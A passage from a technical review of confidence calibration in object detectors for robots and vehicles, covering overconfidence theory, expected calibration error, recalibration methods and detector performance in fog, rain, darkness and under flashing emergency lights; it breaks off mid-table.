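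The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If all the pixel values of an image are multiplied by a factor α, the input moves along a straight line as α grows. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves. In that region each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others widens without limit. For example, if the gap between two logits there is 0.3α − 1, it grows from 2 at α = 10 to 8 at α = 30, and the two-class score rises from 0.88 to 0.9997.

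This holds for almost any starting input, as long as no two labels have the same linear part in a region. Temperature scaling, a calibration method that divides all the logits by a constant, only delays the score's approach to 1. A threshold doesn't help either, because the score eventually passes any threshold below 1.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and the theorem concerns inputs scaled up without bound. Dimming the lights roughly multiplies the pixel values by a factor below 1, which moves the image towards black instead. Clutter puts ordinary pixel values in an unfamiliar arrangement. The theorem therefore does not explain why a robot is confidently wrong in a dark or cluttered room.

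Hein and colleagues also tested how much of the effect remains when pixel values stay within the valid range. For each image of random noise, they found the smallest factor by which they could multiply the pixel values to get 99.9% confidence. The median factor for the CIFAR-10 network was 8.1. They then lowered every value above the valid maximum to that maximum, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. So valid images can also produce false confidence. At a factor of 8.1, however, about 88% of the pixel values would be at their maximum, producing a nearly white picture with scattered dark specks, which a robot's camera is unlikely to record.

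The same researchers tried to fix the problem by training networks to give every label an equal score on noise, including noise altered to raise confidence. The share of house-number images that passed the 95% threshold fell from 78% to 12%, but the share of classroom photographs that passed stayed at about two thirds. The classroom result is more discouraging for robotics, because a new workplace resembles a classroom more than it resembles noise.

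Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Across eight image and text datasets, the outputs tended to move towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best guess possible without seeing the input, which for ten equally common labels is a probability of 0.1 each. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar images produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on terms that are the same for every image. They supported this explanation with a proof for simplified ReLU networks. They also found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network, and could not fully explain when the tendency holds.

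The house numbers fit this pattern, since they scored lower on average than familiar images, but most still passed the confidence threshold. The constant can itself be a confident answer. If 96% of a warehouse model's training images show boxes, the best guess without seeing the image is "box" with a score of 0.96. In a detector, most candidate locations in the training images contain no object, so the constant would presumably be close to "nothing here". Kang and colleagues didn't test detectors, but if the tendency carries over, a detector would miss an unfamiliar obstacle and a driving robot would keep going.

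In *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) lower the confidence scores of unfamiliar images. They train a second network to tell training images from images of the new setting, use it to estimate how likely an image is among the training images relative to the new ones, and multiply the logits by this ratio. With two classes and a ratio of 0.25, a margin of 6 between the logits shrinks to 1.5, and the top score falls from 0.998 to 0.82. In their example, a cluttered picture of a train gets a lower ratio than a clear one. The method needs unlabelled images from the new setting and assumes that only the mix of images has changed, so that a given image would still get the same label.

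### What a box score measures

Detectors have to find objects as well as name them. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, describes two common designs. Faster R-CNN starts with candidate boxes spread over the image, gives each an "objectness" score for how likely it is to contain an object, and discards the low-scoring ones. A second stage then assigns class scores to the remaining boxes and adjusts their edges. An object can therefore be discarded before it receives any class score. RetinaNet skips the objectness stage and classifies candidate boxes directly.

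Both designs use separate output layers for the class and the box edges. A score of 0.9 for "mug" mainly concerns the label, and the box may still fit badly. Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan (2023), in *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection*, count a detection as right only if the label matches and the box overlaps the true one by more than a set amount. Overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box 10 cm square is 3 cm too far left, it shares 70 of 130 square centimetres with the true box, an overlap of 0.54. With a cut-off of 0.5 this counts as correct, but a gripper aimed at the centre of the box would be 3 cm off.

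An open-vocabulary detector such as Grounding DINO lets a person type "stapler" to find one, but its score reflects only the words in the prompt. If the prompt is "mug", the detector doesn't compare the object with "bowl" or "jug" unless somebody adds those words. A longer prompt doesn't necessarily solve this, because one well-matched word is enough for the detector to keep a box. If the prompt is "chipped blue mug", an undamaged white mug could pass by matching only the word "mug".

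A robot's task often involves one particular object, but the detector's score applies to a category. Suppose there are three similar mugs on a table, and one belongs to the person who asked for hers. A perfectly calibrated detector might correctly give each box a score of 0.95 for "mug", so all three would pass a threshold of 0.9. But if nothing else distinguishes the mugs, the chance that a given box holds the requested one is at most one in three. Better calibration of the category scores can't fix this, because they are already correct. The robot needs more information, such as the position of the requested mug, a reference photograph or an answer from the mug's owner.

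The same mismatch occurs when the requested object is hidden and a similar one is in view. The detector can correctly detect a mug while the gripper moves towards the wrong one. The experiments on clutter and occlusion test this case.

### Position and depth

A robot also needs to estimate where an object is, how far away and at what angle. These estimates are continuous numbers, so a distance of 62.3 cm is almost never exactly right. The probability that an estimate is right makes sense only after someone has chosen how much error to accept.

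Many networks provide no basis for such a probability. Küppers explains that the standard way to train box coordinates assumes every error comes from a bell curve of the same fixed width. The width then drops out of the calculation, and training minimizes the squared error. The network outputs a single number for each coordinate, with no indication of whether it is likely to be off by 1 mm or 10 cm.

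Squared error causes another problem when two answers are plausible. If a mug's handle is out of view and equally likely to point left or right, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is halfway between the two directions, where the handle can't be.

A network can learn to output the width σ as well. For an error *d*, the loss then becomes, apart from a constant,

*d*²/(2σ²) + ln σ.

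With an error of 2 cm, the loss is 7.3 if the network outputs a σ of 0.5 cm, 1.2 if it outputs 2 cm, and 2.3 if it outputs 10 cm. The loss is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the network's errors. A designer can then convert σ into a probability. If σ is 1 cm and the bell curve is accurate, the estimate along one axis has a 68% chance of being within 1 cm and a 38% chance of being within 0.5 cm, so the same estimate might be good enough for a wide gripper but too risky for a narrow one. But σ is also learned, and it can be too small in an unfamiliar scene for the same reasons that a class score can be too high. Küppers found that common detectors were miscalibrated in position as well as in class.

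### Noise in the image and gaps in knowledge

Two different problems can produce the same low confidence score. The image may not contain enough information, for example when a black mug stands against a black shelf in dim light. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. The image may also be clear but show an object unlike anything in the training data. This gap in what the model has learned is called epistemic uncertainty.

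The right fallback depends on whether the missing information is in the image or the training data. If the camera didn't record a black mug's outline, more training images of black mugs won't recover it, but adding a lamp might make it visible. Taking another picture helps less when the object is unfamiliar because the training data didn't cover it. A person can identify the object, and engineers can add it to the next training set.

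The boundary between reducible and unavoidable uncertainty depends partly on the equipment. Küppers illustrates this with two groups of points that are fully separate when plotted on two axes but overlap when one axis is removed. Similarly, adding a depth sensor or moving the camera to the side may eliminate noise that seems unavoidable with a single camera.

A softmax score doesn't separate these causes. It reflects the ambiguity the network learned to express in training, and a single trained network doesn't directly show how much its answer might change with different training data or weights.

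### Dropout, ensembles and shared errors

Engineers use Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles to try to reveal gaps in a network's knowledge by producing several answers for the same image. Dropout switches off connections at random during training, originally to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. In Monte Carlo dropout, engineers leave it on after training and run the same image through the network many times. An ensemble is a group of networks, typically with the same design but different random starting weights and a different order of training examples.

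Suppose five runs score an object 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.35 and 0.31 for "mug". The average is 0.70, so a gate with a threshold of 0.9 stays closed, although three of the five runs would each have opened it alone. The spread of the scores also distinguishes this case from one in which all five runs score about 0.70.

Detectors complicate the method because the boxes can move between runs. Software must match boxes that belong to the same object before comparing their scores, and Küppers describes clustering methods for this. Pathiraja and colleagues use dropout during training, placing it just before the layers that output the class and the box. They run each image several times and measure how much the logits and box coordinates vary. An added loss then penalizes the detector if its confidence and certainty differ from its accuracy, or if its certainty about a box differs from the actual overlap.

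Ensembles and dropout detect only the errors on which their runs disagree. Members of an ensemble differ in their starting weights and training order, but they usually learn from the same photographs, with the same labels and the same gaps. If every white cylinder with a handle in the training set was a mug, all five members of an ensemble may classify a measuring jug as a mug with a score of 0.96, giving an average of 0.96 and a spread of zero. When dropout affects only the last layers, the runs share even more, because every run starts from the same processed version of the image. If the earlier layers have lost the difference between a jug and a mug, the last layers can't restore it.

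Agreement among an ensemble's members is weaker evidence the more their errors coincide. If each of five members is wrong on 10% of images, all five will be wrong together on one image in 100,000 when their errors are independent, and on one in ten when they always fail on the same images. Real ensembles fall in between, and training several networks doesn't show where. Agreement on the category "mug" also doesn't show which mug a person wanted. The tests on recorded data and in simulation compare these methods with simpler scores.

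### Large pretrained models

Many newer robots use vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text and can answer questions about a scene. The theory of overconfidence covers these models only in part. The results on separable data apply to a last layer that chooses among classes. A vision-language model often answers in a sequence of words, and its confidence may be a number it generates or one that software computes from the whole sequence. *No Free Efficiency* explicitly excludes sequence-level confidence in language models from its margin formula.

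Recent work is mostly observational. *VL-Calibration* (2026) examined 1,000 answers by hand and sorted the confident errors by cause. The most common cause was visual hallucination, in which a model reports an object or attribute that isn't there or misperceives one that is. Other errors came from faulty shortcuts in reasoning. The study counted any confidence above 0.40 as high, far below the thresholds a robot would normally use, so its breakdown may not hold for errors that pass a strict threshold.

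Making the models larger hasn't reliably helped either. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared models of different sizes on questions about medical images. Larger models usually gave more right answers, but across 15 comparisons with smaller models of the same family, calibration improved in eight and got worse in seven. Medical images are very different from what a robot sees at a workbench, but this is a reason not to assume that a bigger model will make a threshold safer.

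This theory doesn't predict how often a given robot will be confidently wrong, because that depends on what the robot encounters. Suppose a robot's gate accepted 95% of familiar objects and 78% of unfamiliar ones, the same rates at which the CIFAR-10 gate accepted familiar images and house numbers. If one object in 100 were unfamiliar, about 0.8% of the robot's actions would involve an object it had no label for. If one in ten were unfamiliar, about 8% would. Estimating this rate for a real robot requires measuring both the acceptance rates and the share of unfamiliar objects where it works.

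## Calibration measured on labelled images

Researchers usually estimate how often a detector is confidently wrong by running it on labelled images and comparing its scores with the labels. No robot has to move, so a test can cover thousands of images. They usually report the result as an expected calibration error (ECE), a single number that depends on which boxes they include and how closely a box must match the labelled one to count as correct.

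### Calculating ECE

The calculation sorts outputs into groups with similar scores. If group *m* contains *n*<sub>m</sub> of the *N* outputs, then

ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (*n*<sub>m</sub>/*N*) × |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − mean score<sub>m</sub>|.

Here are 100 invented outputs in three groups.

| Score range | Outputs | Mean score | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
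| 0.6 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| below 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.07. The middle group is underconfident and the other two are overconfident. These errors don't cancel because the formula uses absolute gaps. Comparing the overall mean score (0.81) with the overall accuracy (0.77) would give a gap of only 0.04.

With a threshold of 0.9, the robot acts only on outputs in the top group, where 10% are wrong although the scores imply 5%. The bottom group, on which the robot would never act, contributes most to the ECE.

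The number of groups also affects the result. Opposite errors can cancel out within a wide group, while a narrow group may contain too few outputs to measure accuracy reliably. In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) used 20 groups for the basic measure and ignored any with fewer than eight detections.

### Which boxes count, and which count as right

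A classifier gives one answer per image, so its accuracy is easy to define. A detector can return any number of boxes, and each is correct only if it has the right label and overlaps enough with a real object. Precision, the share of detected boxes that are correct, therefore replaces accuracy in the formula.

The overlap requirement alone can greatly change the measured calibration error. Küppers and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. With the same detector and scores, the calibration error was 0.192 when they required an overlap of 0.6 and 0.325 when they required 0.75. A robot with a narrow gripper needs the stricter requirement, so a published ECE based on loose overlap would understate the robot's calibration error.

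The result also depends on the lowest score researchers include. Suppose the detector in the table also returns 900 boxes with scores near 0.02, of which 2% are right. These boxes are perfectly calibrated, and including them cuts the ECE from 0.07 to 0.007, but the gate at 0.9 still makes the same mistakes. Küppers and colleagues counted only boxes that scored at least 0.3.

This choice is especially awkward for DETR, a detector that returns 100 predictions for every image, however few objects it contains. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) explains that such detectors learn to give each object one main prediction and to suppress the scores of the others. A low score can mean that the object is hard to identify or that another box already covers it. The measured calibration error therefore depends on whether it includes the suppressed boxes.

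According to Taylor and colleagues, Kuzucu and colleagues found that common test procedures measure accuracy on one set of boxes and calibration on another. They recommend measuring both on the boxes that pass the system's threshold, which are much closer to what a robot would act on.

Errors in the labels matter as well. If the annotators overlooked a mug, a correct detection of it counts as a confident mistake.

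### Objects that have no score

The calculation leaves out missed objects because, as Küppers and colleagues point out, an object without a detection has no score to compare with the truth. A detector that finds only one pedestrian in ten can therefore have an ECE near zero if its confidence scores match how often its detections are correct.

Some missed objects have a score inside the detector. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022) shows a giraffe for which DETR gave "background" a slightly higher probability than "giraffe", presumably because of a fence. Software that keeps only the top answer reports nothing there. Huseljic and colleagues therefore also evaluate the raw predictions and the probabilities of every class. They found that detectors often look well calibrated on their top answer but not on the rest. This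 wider evaluation can't help with an object for which the detector produced no suitable box.

A driving robot needs the probability that a stretch of floor is empty, and *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that ordinary detectors don't provide one. Combining scores for individual pixels doesn't solve the problem. If each pixel has a 99.9% chance of being empty and the software treats the pixels as independent, it gives a region of 1,000 pixels a 37% chance of being empty. With a sharper camera, the same floor might cover 10,000 pixels, and the estimate would fall almost to zero.

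### From classifiers to detectors

Modern work on calibration began with classifiers. Guo and colleagues popularized ECE in 2017 when they reported that newer, more accurate networks were often overconfident. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared many methods on shifted data and, according to a summary by Huseljic and colleagues, found that the uncertainty estimates got worse.

In 2020, Küppers and colleagues showed that a detector's calibration error varies across the image. It was higher near the edges and changed with the width and height of the bounding box. This matters on a road because a pedestrian stepping off the pavement often first appears at the edge of the image.

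Their detection ECE (D-ECE) groups boxes by position and size as well as by score, then compares precision with mean score in each group. In an artificial example, they built a detector whose scores were furthest off near the borders. Lowering every score by the same rule gave an ordinary ECE of 0.011. A correction that also used position matched the true precision much better across the image, but its ordinary ECE was higher, at 0.022, because the ordinary measure had averaged the first correction's errors at the edge with its opposite errors in the middle.

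D-ECE is limited in practice because the number of groups multiplies with every property added. Küppers and colleagues split each of three properties into eight divisions, which makes 512 groups. They warn against comparing D-ECE values calculated with different properties or numbers of groups.

### Current detectors in bad weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a driving dataset, and tested them without adjustment on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another dataset, ACDC. A predicted box needed an overlap above 0.5 with the labelled box to count as correct. The table shows four of the detectors. Its last column gives the relative loss in mean average precision (mAP), an accuracy measure that combines precision with the share of objects found.

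| Detector | ECE, clear | ECE, fog | ECE, rain | ECE, snow | mAP lost in rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 29% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 24% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 19% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 35% |

The YOLO detectors stayed well calibrated by this measure but lost about a quarter or more of their accuracy in rain. Faster R-CNN lost less accuracy, yet its calibration got clearly worse. Calibration and accuracy can evidently move separately, so a designer can't infer one from the other. (The same ranking of detectors by ECE held at night.)

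The results for pedestrians help explain the YOLO figures. From clear weather to rain, YOLOv8n's precision on people barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, but its recall, the share of real people it found, fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Its performance therefore worsened mainly because it missed more people, and ECE does not count missed people.

Pathiraja and colleagues found something similar when they tested Deformable DETR, a later variant of DETR, on the street scenes in Cityscapes and on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog. Average precision dropped from 0.71 on Cityscapes to 0.26 on the foggy version, while D-ECE barely changed, from 0.097 to 0.095.

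Two factors may distort the comparison between detectors in the weather test. Mahin and colleagues average over all detections and state no minimum score in their definition of ECE, so a detector that returns many low-scoring boxes may look better calibrated. DETR reached an mAP of only 0.28 on clear images, compared with 0.60 for YOLOv8n, so its poor calibration may come from this training run rather than its design.

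The comparison between clear and bad weather is also confounded, because the dataset changes along with the weather. YOLO11m did slightly better on ACDC's fog images than on BDD100K's clear ones. Fog is unlikely to have helped, and the ACDC scenes were more likely easier in some other way.

### Three ways to correct the scores

Recalibration changes the scores after training without changing the network. All three common methods need labelled images that the network has not trained on. Engineers run the detector on these images, mark each box right or wrong, and fit a function that maps each old score to a new one.

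Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, *T*. For a single class with a sigmoid output, a logit of 3 gives a score of 0.95. With *T* = 2, the logit becomes 1.5 and the score 0.82. The method needs little data because it fits only one number, but it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and cannot move any score across 0.5.

Platt scaling also adds a shift. The new score is the sigmoid of *wz* + *b*, where *z* is the old logit and *w* and *b* are fitted numbers. With *w* = 0.5 and *b* = −1, the score of 0.95 becomes 0.62 and the score of 0.5 becomes 0.27. This can correct a detector whose scores are too high everywhere. As Küppers explains, the function always increases, so the order of the detections and their average precision don't change.

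Isotonic regression replaces the fixed formula with a series of steps that never go down. Wherever higher-scoring detections are right less often than lower-scoring ones, it merges the two groups and gives them their average accuracy as a score. It gives the ten detections from the first section these scores.

| Detections | Old scores | New score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.95, 0.91 | 1.00 |
| C, D, E, F | 0.88 to 0.66 | 0.75 |
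| G, H, I | 0.58 to 0.41 | 0.67 |
| J | 0.30 | 0 |

The ECE on these ten detections is now exactly zero. But the score of 1.00 comes from just two examples, so the method needs far more data to be useful. The similar mug, C, now has the same score as three correct detections, so no threshold can separate it from them.

Ties like these can also distort the measurement. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), a study of systems that detect faked media, found that ECE can depend on how the software orders tied scores. If the file lists the correct outputs first, the bias is always in the same direction.

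These corrections can work very well when the new images resemble the ones used for fitting. Küppers and colleagues fitted them on 70% of a set of COCO images and tested them on the rest. Platt scaling cut Faster R-CNN's calibration error from 0.192 to 0.013. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) also reports large reductions on COCO and two other datasets, with isotonic regression performing better than Platt scaling.

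Correcting scores without accounting for box size leaves errors that depend on size. For SSD, another detector in the COCO tests, D-ECE across box widths and heights was 0.114 before correction and 0.107 after Platt scaling. A correction that used width and height as well as the score reduced it to 0.047. A robot whose camera sees mostly small, distant objects could therefore have badly calibrated scores even if the average over all sizes looks good.

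Results for temperature scaling are less consistent. Pathiraja and colleagues found that it raised the calibration error of FCOS, a detector that makes predictions at several scales, from 0.154 to 0.173 on COCO. They suggest that a single temperature may not suit all the scales. The choice of images used to fit the temperature can also put the method at a disadvantage. *Cal-DETR* (2023), for example, tested it on Cityscapes but fitted the temperature on images from BDD100K.

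*Cal-DETR* trains the detector so that its scores start out better calibrated. According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), Kuzucu and colleagues retested it under their stricter procedure, and isotonic regression beat it by more than 0.07 in D-ECE on COCO. Simple corrections such as isotonic regression may therefore have looked weak in earlier comparisons partly because of how researchers tested them.

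The empty-space study shows that these methods can be effective but fragile. For regions of one fixed size, the uncorrected ECE was 0.9915. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.5435, probably because it can't move a score past 0.5, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.0023. When the researchers applied the same correction to regions of other sizes, the error returned to about its original level.

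### Corrected scores after a shift

A correction fitted on clear images replaces each score with how often boxes with that score were right in those images. If boxes with a score of 0.8 were right 75% of the time in clear images but are right 50% of the time in fog, the correction will still turn 0.8 into 0.75 in fog.

Recalibration may still help. Taylor and colleagues report that Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression to improve calibration on Foggy Cityscapes, using a measure that accounts for how well each box fits. The fog still made the boxes fit worse. A recalibrated score can indicate that a box is probably in the wrong place, but it can't correct the box's position. A robot with such a detector would ideally defer more often, but it would not complete more of its tasks.

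Missed objects are another problem. Taylor and colleagues describe a test by Oksuz and colleagues, who trained a version of Faster R-CNN on one driving dataset and tested it on another. At the chosen thresholds, most of its errors were missed objects. Both groups set their thresholds once, on images like the training images, so neither had a guaranteed miss rate once the images changed.

Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) explain in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* that if the first stage of a detector such as Faster R-CNN proposes no box around an object, improving the classification stage can't recover it. Recalibration can't either, because it comes even later. They therefore treat calibration and the share of objects covered by proposals as separate requirements for a detector in a new setting.

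*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested drone detectors in simulated fog. Confidence and recall fell, but correct boxes kept an average overlap of about 0.75 with the real drone at every fog level. This is weak evidence that fog doesn't affect how well boxes fit, because a box that fog had pushed far off target would count as wrong and be left out of the average.

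### More varied training images

Engineers can also prepare a detector for changed conditions by training it on more varied images. In *Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection*, Danish, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained Faster R-CNN with added copies of the training images that were blurred, noisy or otherwise altered. They left out weather effects to keep the weather tests fair. They trained one detector on ordinary photographs and tested it on finding objects in artwork, and trained another on sunny street scenes and tested it in other conditions.

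| Test images | mAP, original training | mAP, varied images | D-ECE, original training | D-ECE, varied images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 0.257 | 0.342 | 0.119 | 0.145 |
| Watercolours | 0.445 | 0.530 | 0.185 | 0.214 |
| Comics | 0.189 | 0.242 | 0.154 | 0.174 |
| Rain at dusk | 0.300 | 0.370 | 0.293 | 0.302 |
| Daytime fog | 0.331 | 0.356 | 0.258 | 0.257 |

Accuracy improved in every row, and calibration got worse in every row except fog. Calibration also got slightly worse on both night-time sets. Engineers who retrain a detector and keep the old threshold may therefore get a robot that finds more objects but is also more overconfident about its mistakes. Danish and colleagues saw examples of this, with more high-confidence false detections than before.

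They attribute the effect to the training loss, which pushes the network towards high confidence. An image of a dog is still labelled "dog" when blurring has removed most of the dog's outline, so the network learns to be confident on very little evidence.

But varied images don't always harm calibration. When Danish and colleagues added a penalty for different predictions on the original and altered versions of an image, D-ECE fell below its level with the original training on all seven shifts. On clip art it was 0.107, and mAP rose further to 0.389. In a separate test on microscope images of malaria, varied images alone slightly improved calibration, from 0.084 to 0.080. The effect depends on the data, so engineers should measure calibration again after any retraining.

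### What an average can hide from a gate

Suppose a household robot's detector gives 400 boxes a score above 0.9, with a mean of 0.95, and 380 of them are on the object the robot needs. Accuracy is also 0.95, so this group's calibration gap is zero. Now suppose that 25 of the boxes come from tables with two similar mugs, and that all 20 errors are among them. The robot would pick up the wrong mug in 80% of those cases. The ECE would be the same if the errors were spread evenly over all 400 boxes.

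D-ECE would reveal the problem only if the errors correlated with the box's position or size. Ordinary datasets such as COCO also label an object only as a mug, so all 20 errors would count as correct detections.

ECE also gives every error the same weight, whether the robot picks up the wrong mug or a knife. A low ECE on suitable images is good evidence that the scores are right on average. To find out whether the gate stops the 20 errors, somebody has to test it on tables with similar mugs, label which mug was wanted, and count the errors above the threshold.

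## Experiments on lighting

A change in lighting can affect a detector's output in three ways. It can lower the scores of correct detections, make objects disappear from the output, or leave wrong detections with high scores. The first two mostly make a grasping robot wait, but they put a driving robot in danger. A wrong detection with a high score sends a gripper to the wrong object.

### What happens before the detector runs

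The amount of light a camera pixel collects during an exposure varies by chance, and this variation is called noise. A pixel that receives 10,000 photons on average typically varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that receives 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. A mug that reflects 5% more light than the shelf behind it is therefore easy to tell from the shelf in good light, but in dim light the noise in each pixel is larger than the difference. Brightening the picture afterwards multiplies the noise along with the difference. Combining many pixels helps, but less for small or distant objects.

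Most cameras adjust to dim light automatically. Turkar, Kim and Dantu (2025), in *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk*, explain that auto-exposure usually aims for an average brightness of about half the maximum. In the dark, the camera can amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise, or keep the shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves. If an object crosses the picture at 1,000 pixels per second, a 15-millisecond exposure smears it over 15 pixels. Long exposures also limit how many images the camera can take each second.

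An image can have the right average brightness even though the part that matters is too dark. If a sunny window fills half the picture, the camera shortens the exposure, and a mug in the shadow beside it comes out too dark. A longer exposure would make the mug visible, but the pixels in the window would reach their maximum value and lose all detail. Shadows also create edges that a detector can mistake for an object's outline.

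Glare adds light that didn't come from the object. Light from a strong lamp or low sun scatters inside the lens and covers part of the picture with haze or streaks, called lens flare. An object behind the flare may be well lit but have too little contrast to recognize.

### A clear-day threshold at night

Taylor and colleagues measured how a threshold set in daylight performs at night. They used YOLOv8x, a detector trained on everyday photographs, without retraining it. They chose its threshold by conformal risk control, to keep the average share of objects missed at or below 20%. With a threshold calibrated on clear daytime road images, the detector missed 28–36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds calibrated on night images brought the misses within the limit, but produced 43–117 false alarms per image.

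Lowering the threshold recovered roughly 8–16 of every 100 objects, which the detector had found but scored below the daytime threshold. Depending on the conditions, 11–18% of objects had no matching box even at a score of 0.001. If the share at night was near 18%, a threshold could lose only about two more objects in every 100 before misses exceeded the 20% limit, so the software would have to keep nearly every low-scoring box that might be real.

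Suppose the software finds eight of the ten real objects in a night image. With 43–117 false alarms, between 84% and 94% of the boxes it keeps are wrong, and a vehicle that braked for every box could hardly move.

No other threshold avoids this, because a threshold only sets the cutoff in the detector's ranking. If a pedestrian in dark clothing scores 0.02 and a hundred patches of road score higher, any threshold that keeps the pedestrian also keeps all the patches. A second model could move the pedestrian up the ranking, but finding an object that has no box requires a better image, another sensor or a better detector.

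Some of the false alarms may be real cars that the annotators couldn't see in the dark and so didn't label. The count also doesn't show how many false alarms had high scores. At the low thresholds needed at night, most of them may have scored far below the threshold a grasping robot would use, so the result is weak evidence about false confidence.

The work is still in progress, and Taylor and colleagues give the night results only as ranges. They also found that separate thresholds for each weather condition hardly help minimize a weighted total of misses and false alarms, which was between 0.98 and 1.03 times the total with a single threshold. Separate thresholds are useful for keeping the miss rate constant. A designer who fixes how many false alarms one avoided miss is worth can use roughly the same threshold day and night, but has to accept more misses at night.

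### Calibration at night

The weather test by Mahin and colleagues also included 487 night images.

| Detector | ECE, clear | ECE, night | People found, clear | People found, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 45% | 25% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.014 | 54% | 32% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 55% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 59% | 39% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 55% | 31% |

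The YOLO detectors had a slightly lower calibration error at night, even though they found about 20 fewer people in every 100. When YOLOv8m reported a person, it was right 78% of the time at night and 74% of the time in clear daylight. An engineer who monitored only calibration and precision would have concluded that the model worked at least as well at night as in daylight.

YOLO11m's precision on trucks fell from 0.67 in daylight to 0.13 at night, even though it made fewer false truck detections per image at night. The night images contained only 22 trucks, and the detector found five of them, so a precision of 0.13 implies about 35 false detections. That is 0.07 per image, compared with about 0.18 in daylight. Real trucks were about 14 times rarer at night, and the chance that a detection is right depends on how common the object is as well as on how well the detector works.

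As with the other weather results, Mahin and colleagues don't state a minimum score, so the table can't rank the detectors fairly. The precision and recall figures imply about five boxes per night image for YOLO11m, 16 for DETR and 18 for Faster R-CNN, in scenes with about six labelled objects. It is also unclear whether they calculated ECE on these boxes.

DETR's result is still evidence of overconfidence. On the same figures, only about 19% of its boxes at night were right. Scores can be too low by at most the share of boxes that are right. If the ECE covers the same boxes, underconfidence therefore accounts for at most 0.19 of the 0.58, and at least two thirds of the ECE comes from scores that were too high. But the dataset changed along with the light, as it did in the other weather tests, so the increase from 0.44 to 0.58 can't be attributed to darkness alone.

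The headline loss of accuracy at night, 50–63% of mAP, also needs careful interpretation. mAP weights the four object classes equally, so half of it depends on just 79 buses and trucks. For cars alone, the loss was 22–34%.

### Flashing lights on a parked car

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied a much faster change in lighting, the flashing of emergency lights, to see whether it could help explain why cars using driver assistance have hit parked emergency vehicles. They filmed a car with flashing lights on its roof, using cameras from seven commercial driver-assistance systems, including a Tesla Model 3's, and ran four publicly available detectors on the footage. They had no access to the manufacturers' own detectors, so the results don't show what those systems would have detected.

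With the flashing lights off, the detectors gave the car in the Tesla footage a steady score above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, a detector called SSD scored the same car 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. Footage from the other cameras showed similar swings.

A light sensor pointed at one set of lights measured a peak at about 1.3 flashes per second, and the scores of all four detectors varied at the same rate. This is good evidence that the flashing caused the swings in the scores. The camera recorded 24 frames per second, so one cycle lasted about 18 frames, and a car's score could stay below the threshold for several frames in a row. Feldman and colleagues added three trackers to one detector, and none made up for the lost detections.

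Faster R-CNN's confidence depended on the color of the lights. With blue lights, it scored the car above 0.9 in 90% of frames. With red and blue lights, it scored the car below 0.4 in 20% of frames, so a vehicle that ignored detections below 0.4 would have missed the car in those frames.

To test the effect of darkness, the researchers filmed a car from five metres away as daylight faded, with the flashing lights on and off. With them off, all four detectors kept high scores even in the dark. With them on, the range of scores widened as it got darker, and Faster R-CNN's lowest score fell from 0.95 in the brightest conditions to 0.59 in complete darkness. Darkness did little harm without glare from the lights, though this may not hold for a car 100 metres away.

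The car was present in all these tests, so they measure whether correct detections lose score or disappear, not whether flare makes detectors report objects that don't exist. The researchers also warn that someone could deliberately use such lights to disrupt a vehicle's perception.

Feldman and colleagues tried four existing methods for removing flare on online videos of emergency vehicles, but these did not raise the scores much. Faster R-CNN averaged 0.63 on the original frames and at most 0.59 on the cleaned ones.

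Their own defence, Caracetamol, runs the original detector alongside a retrained copy and combines their detections. The original runs on the unaltered image. The copy, which they retrained on night images with artificial flashes, runs on a version of the image from which a network has removed flare. The table shows the results for two detectors.

| Detector | Average score | Scores above 0.5 | Scores above 0.8 |
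|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, original | 0.50 | 51% | 24% |
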